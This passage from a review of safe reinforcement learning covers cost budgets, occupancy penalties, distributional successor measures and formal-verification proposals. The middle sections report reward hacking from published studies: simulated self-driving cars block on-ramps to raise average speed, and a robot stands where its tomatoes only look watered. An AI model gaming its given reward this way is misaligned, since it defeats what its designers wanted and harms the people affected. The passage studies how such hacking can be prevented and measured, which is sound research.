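| Two | TRPO-PID | 15 | 0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
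| Three | SafeDSR | 1,324 | 682 | −2.7 | 5.8 |
| Three | SafeDQN | 595 | 0 | −10.0 | 5.3 |
| Three | TRPO-PID | 4 | 0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |

A reward of −10 means the agent wandered for all 1,000 steps, so TRPO-PID kept its costs down in the larger mazes without doing the task. In those mazes, SafeDSR was clearly the best at reaching the goal within budget. The paper reports that SafeDSR also kept its average cost below the budget there, but it did so only with two rooms. With three, the cost was 5.8, and the ordinary average over all ten training runs was 26.0. The comparison with TRPO-PID also favours SafeDSR because the researchers tuned SafeDSR for these mazes but left the established methods at their default settings.

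Roughly 40% to 50% of SafeDSR's successful episodes went over budget, partly because λ stayed at zero for the first 100,000 steps and the agent kept making a quarter of its moves at random. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a robot learning this way among people would cause many of the accidents the budget is meant to prevent.

Girstl and colleagues then moved the forbidden areas. For one new layout, the agent found a suitable route after relearning only its reward and cost weights. In a harder test, they swapped the allowed and forbidden areas, and the agent still found a way through. It generally did better if its features had been trained in advance on positions from the whole maze, because an agent that has learned to avoid an area knows little about it. Their evidence is mainly plotted routes, because they considered rewards and costs hard to compare across layouts. They also say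 that the agent generally has to relearn ψ if its policy changes too much.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A budget covers only the harms that somebody has listed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, try to avoid unlisted harms by keeping an agent's occupancy close to that of a policy people already trust. They address reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given (the proxy) but badly on what its designers wanted (the true reward). In a traffic simulator, for instance, they rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, and the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

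Average speed had seemed a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The researchers define a proxy by this kind of correlation, r, between the two rewards in the situations that the trusted policy visits. They call it reward hacking when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the trusted one. They then prove that

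gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

with both gains measured from the trusted policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The term χ² measures how far the new occupancies μ have moved from the trusted ones μ₀, after scaling each set to add up to 1:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

Suppose the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in some region, and a new policy spends 2% there but divides the rest of its time in the same proportions. Then χ² is 0.01, and with r = 0.6 the proxy has to improve by only 0.08 standard deviations to rule out a loss of true reward. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in the region, χ² is 0.82 and the proxy has to improve by 0.72 standard deviations. The guarantee disappears if the new policy does anything the trusted one never does, because the correlation contains no information about such cases.

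Language-model training commonly uses a different penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions in each state. This can miss large changes, as a small difference in each choice may lead the agent somewhere quite different. The robot with a 1% chance of slipping at each step ended up spending half its discounted time in the pit, and a 1% change in its choices could have the same effect. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one let the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. (For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.)

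To penalise occupancy, the researchers train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's. Its output estimates μ/μ₀, and the agent loses reward where this ratio is high. The table shows the true reward with the best penalty strength in each case. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the diabetes simulation, it counted the price of insulin instead of the patient's health. In the last environment, it rewarded a robot for standing where all its tomatoes looked watered, even if they were not.

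| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy with a penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

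The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all four environments and outperformed the action penalty in each. But it also held the agent back. In the pandemic simulation, training with the penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. And if the trusted policy regularly causes some harm, the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from causing it too.

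Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained with this penalty still entered some states that the trusted policy rarely or never visits. In theory the penalty there should be enormous, but the second network had received too little training to estimate the ratio accurately. Training it for longer greatly reduced the problem. Their bound on the average error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. They point out that the original experiments chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

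Their own method trains the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It had better worst-case results than the original penalty. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method also shows which weights would make the policy score worst, so the designer can see which parts of the proxy most need checking.

### What an average leaves out

Cost budgets usually limit an average. A policy that costs 1 in every run and a policy that costs 100 in one run out of 100 and 0 in the rest both average 1, so both meet a budget of 5. The second causes occasional disasters, but M can't be used to tell the two apart.

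The distributional successor measure, introduced in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024), stores a separate occupancy row for each route an agent might take, along with the route's probability. In the paper's example, an agent walks to the fork of a T-shaped maze, where it turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. An ordinary SR blends these routes into one row. With separate rows, multiplying each by the rewards gives the total reward for that route, and so the whole range of possible outcomes, even for rewards the agent has never seen before.

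The overseer can then limit the bad outcomes. A common way to score them is to average the reward over the worst 40% of runs. The researchers tested two policies in a grid where random wind pushes the agent toward the corners. For one reward function, the first policy had the higher average reward, but the second did better in its worst 40% of runs. The distributional measure ranked the policies correctly by both criteria, whereas an ordinary SR can rank them only by their averages. The distributional measure also predicted the spread of outcomes much more accurately than a learned one-step model, whose errors accumulated over long simulated runs.

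The worst 40% of outcomes includes far more than rare disasters. In large environments, the method represents the possible futures with a fixed number of equally weighted networks. With 50 networks, each represents 2% of the probability, so an accident that happens once in 1,000 runs has no network of its own. The method was tested on two small tasks and assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Like M, it describes only one policy.

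### From estimates to guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that estimates and tests are not enough for AI systems that could do serious harm. They want developers to provide a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The specification could limit the probability of reaching certain states, and occupancy expresses this kind of limit well.

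A learned occupancy map is a poor candidate for the world model, though, because the model has to predict the results of whatever the AI system does, and an SR covers only one policy. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They place a trained black-box simulator near the bottom, below models that human experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. A network that predicts occupancy is at least as opaque as such a simulator. An exact table is better, because an auditor may be able to recover the transitions from it and check them.

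The proposal allows the model to give a range instead of an exact value, as long as the range contains the true value. Suppose engineers know only that an agent in the middle of the corridor goes right with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With γ = 0.5, its discounted chance of getting from the left end to the right end is then at most 0.167. This bound is less precise than the 0.143 for a probability of exactly 0.5, but it holds for the whole range. If the model may be wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows.

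Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of the situations that matter most. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in such missions. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require a simulation of the human body far beyond current science, along with detailed data about the body's starting state.

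*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee depends on a model, but argues that a cautious model can still support useful guarantees. A model that correctly predicts that a temperature will be below 50 degrees may be enough, even if it can't predict the exact figure. The essay also recommends proofs that cover short periods, and monitors that switch to a backup when observations stop matching the model. This seems a good answer for machines with measurable limits, such as a power grid. It is less convincing for harms that depend on how people will use advice, because even listing the relevant states is hard.

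Limiting an agent may also make it less capable. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if an AI system never makes false claims, and people assume it never does, it must fail on some problems that a human can easily solve. The result covers graph reachability, or whether a route exists from one state to another. The proof depends on strict definitions, and the paper notes that real systems may use looser ones.

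Ammann reports that international agreement on requiring such checks for powerful AI has become less likely. ARIA's programme now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce verified software and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. Engineers can write down the states and rules in these areas, so Dickson's objection is weaker there.

Even an accurate model may lack information needed for a safety argument. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or how the system carries out its actions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), written for a safety assurance team at the University of York, lists what a model should represent: the assumptions behind it, its uncertainty, causes and effects, acceptable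 behaviour, and the conditions in which the system may operate.

An ordinary occupancy map contains little of this. Its entries depend on a policy and an environment that the map doesn't record, and an entry based on three visits looks the same as one based on three million. The designer has to supply the costs and limits separately. The map can show what tends to follow an action, but not what would happen if something outside its states changed. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car approved for certain weather and sensor conditions. If the car learned its map in clear weather and visibility isn't part of the state, its predicted chance of a collision will be the same in fog. A separate monitor would have to detect the fog and decide whether the car should still rely on that prediction.
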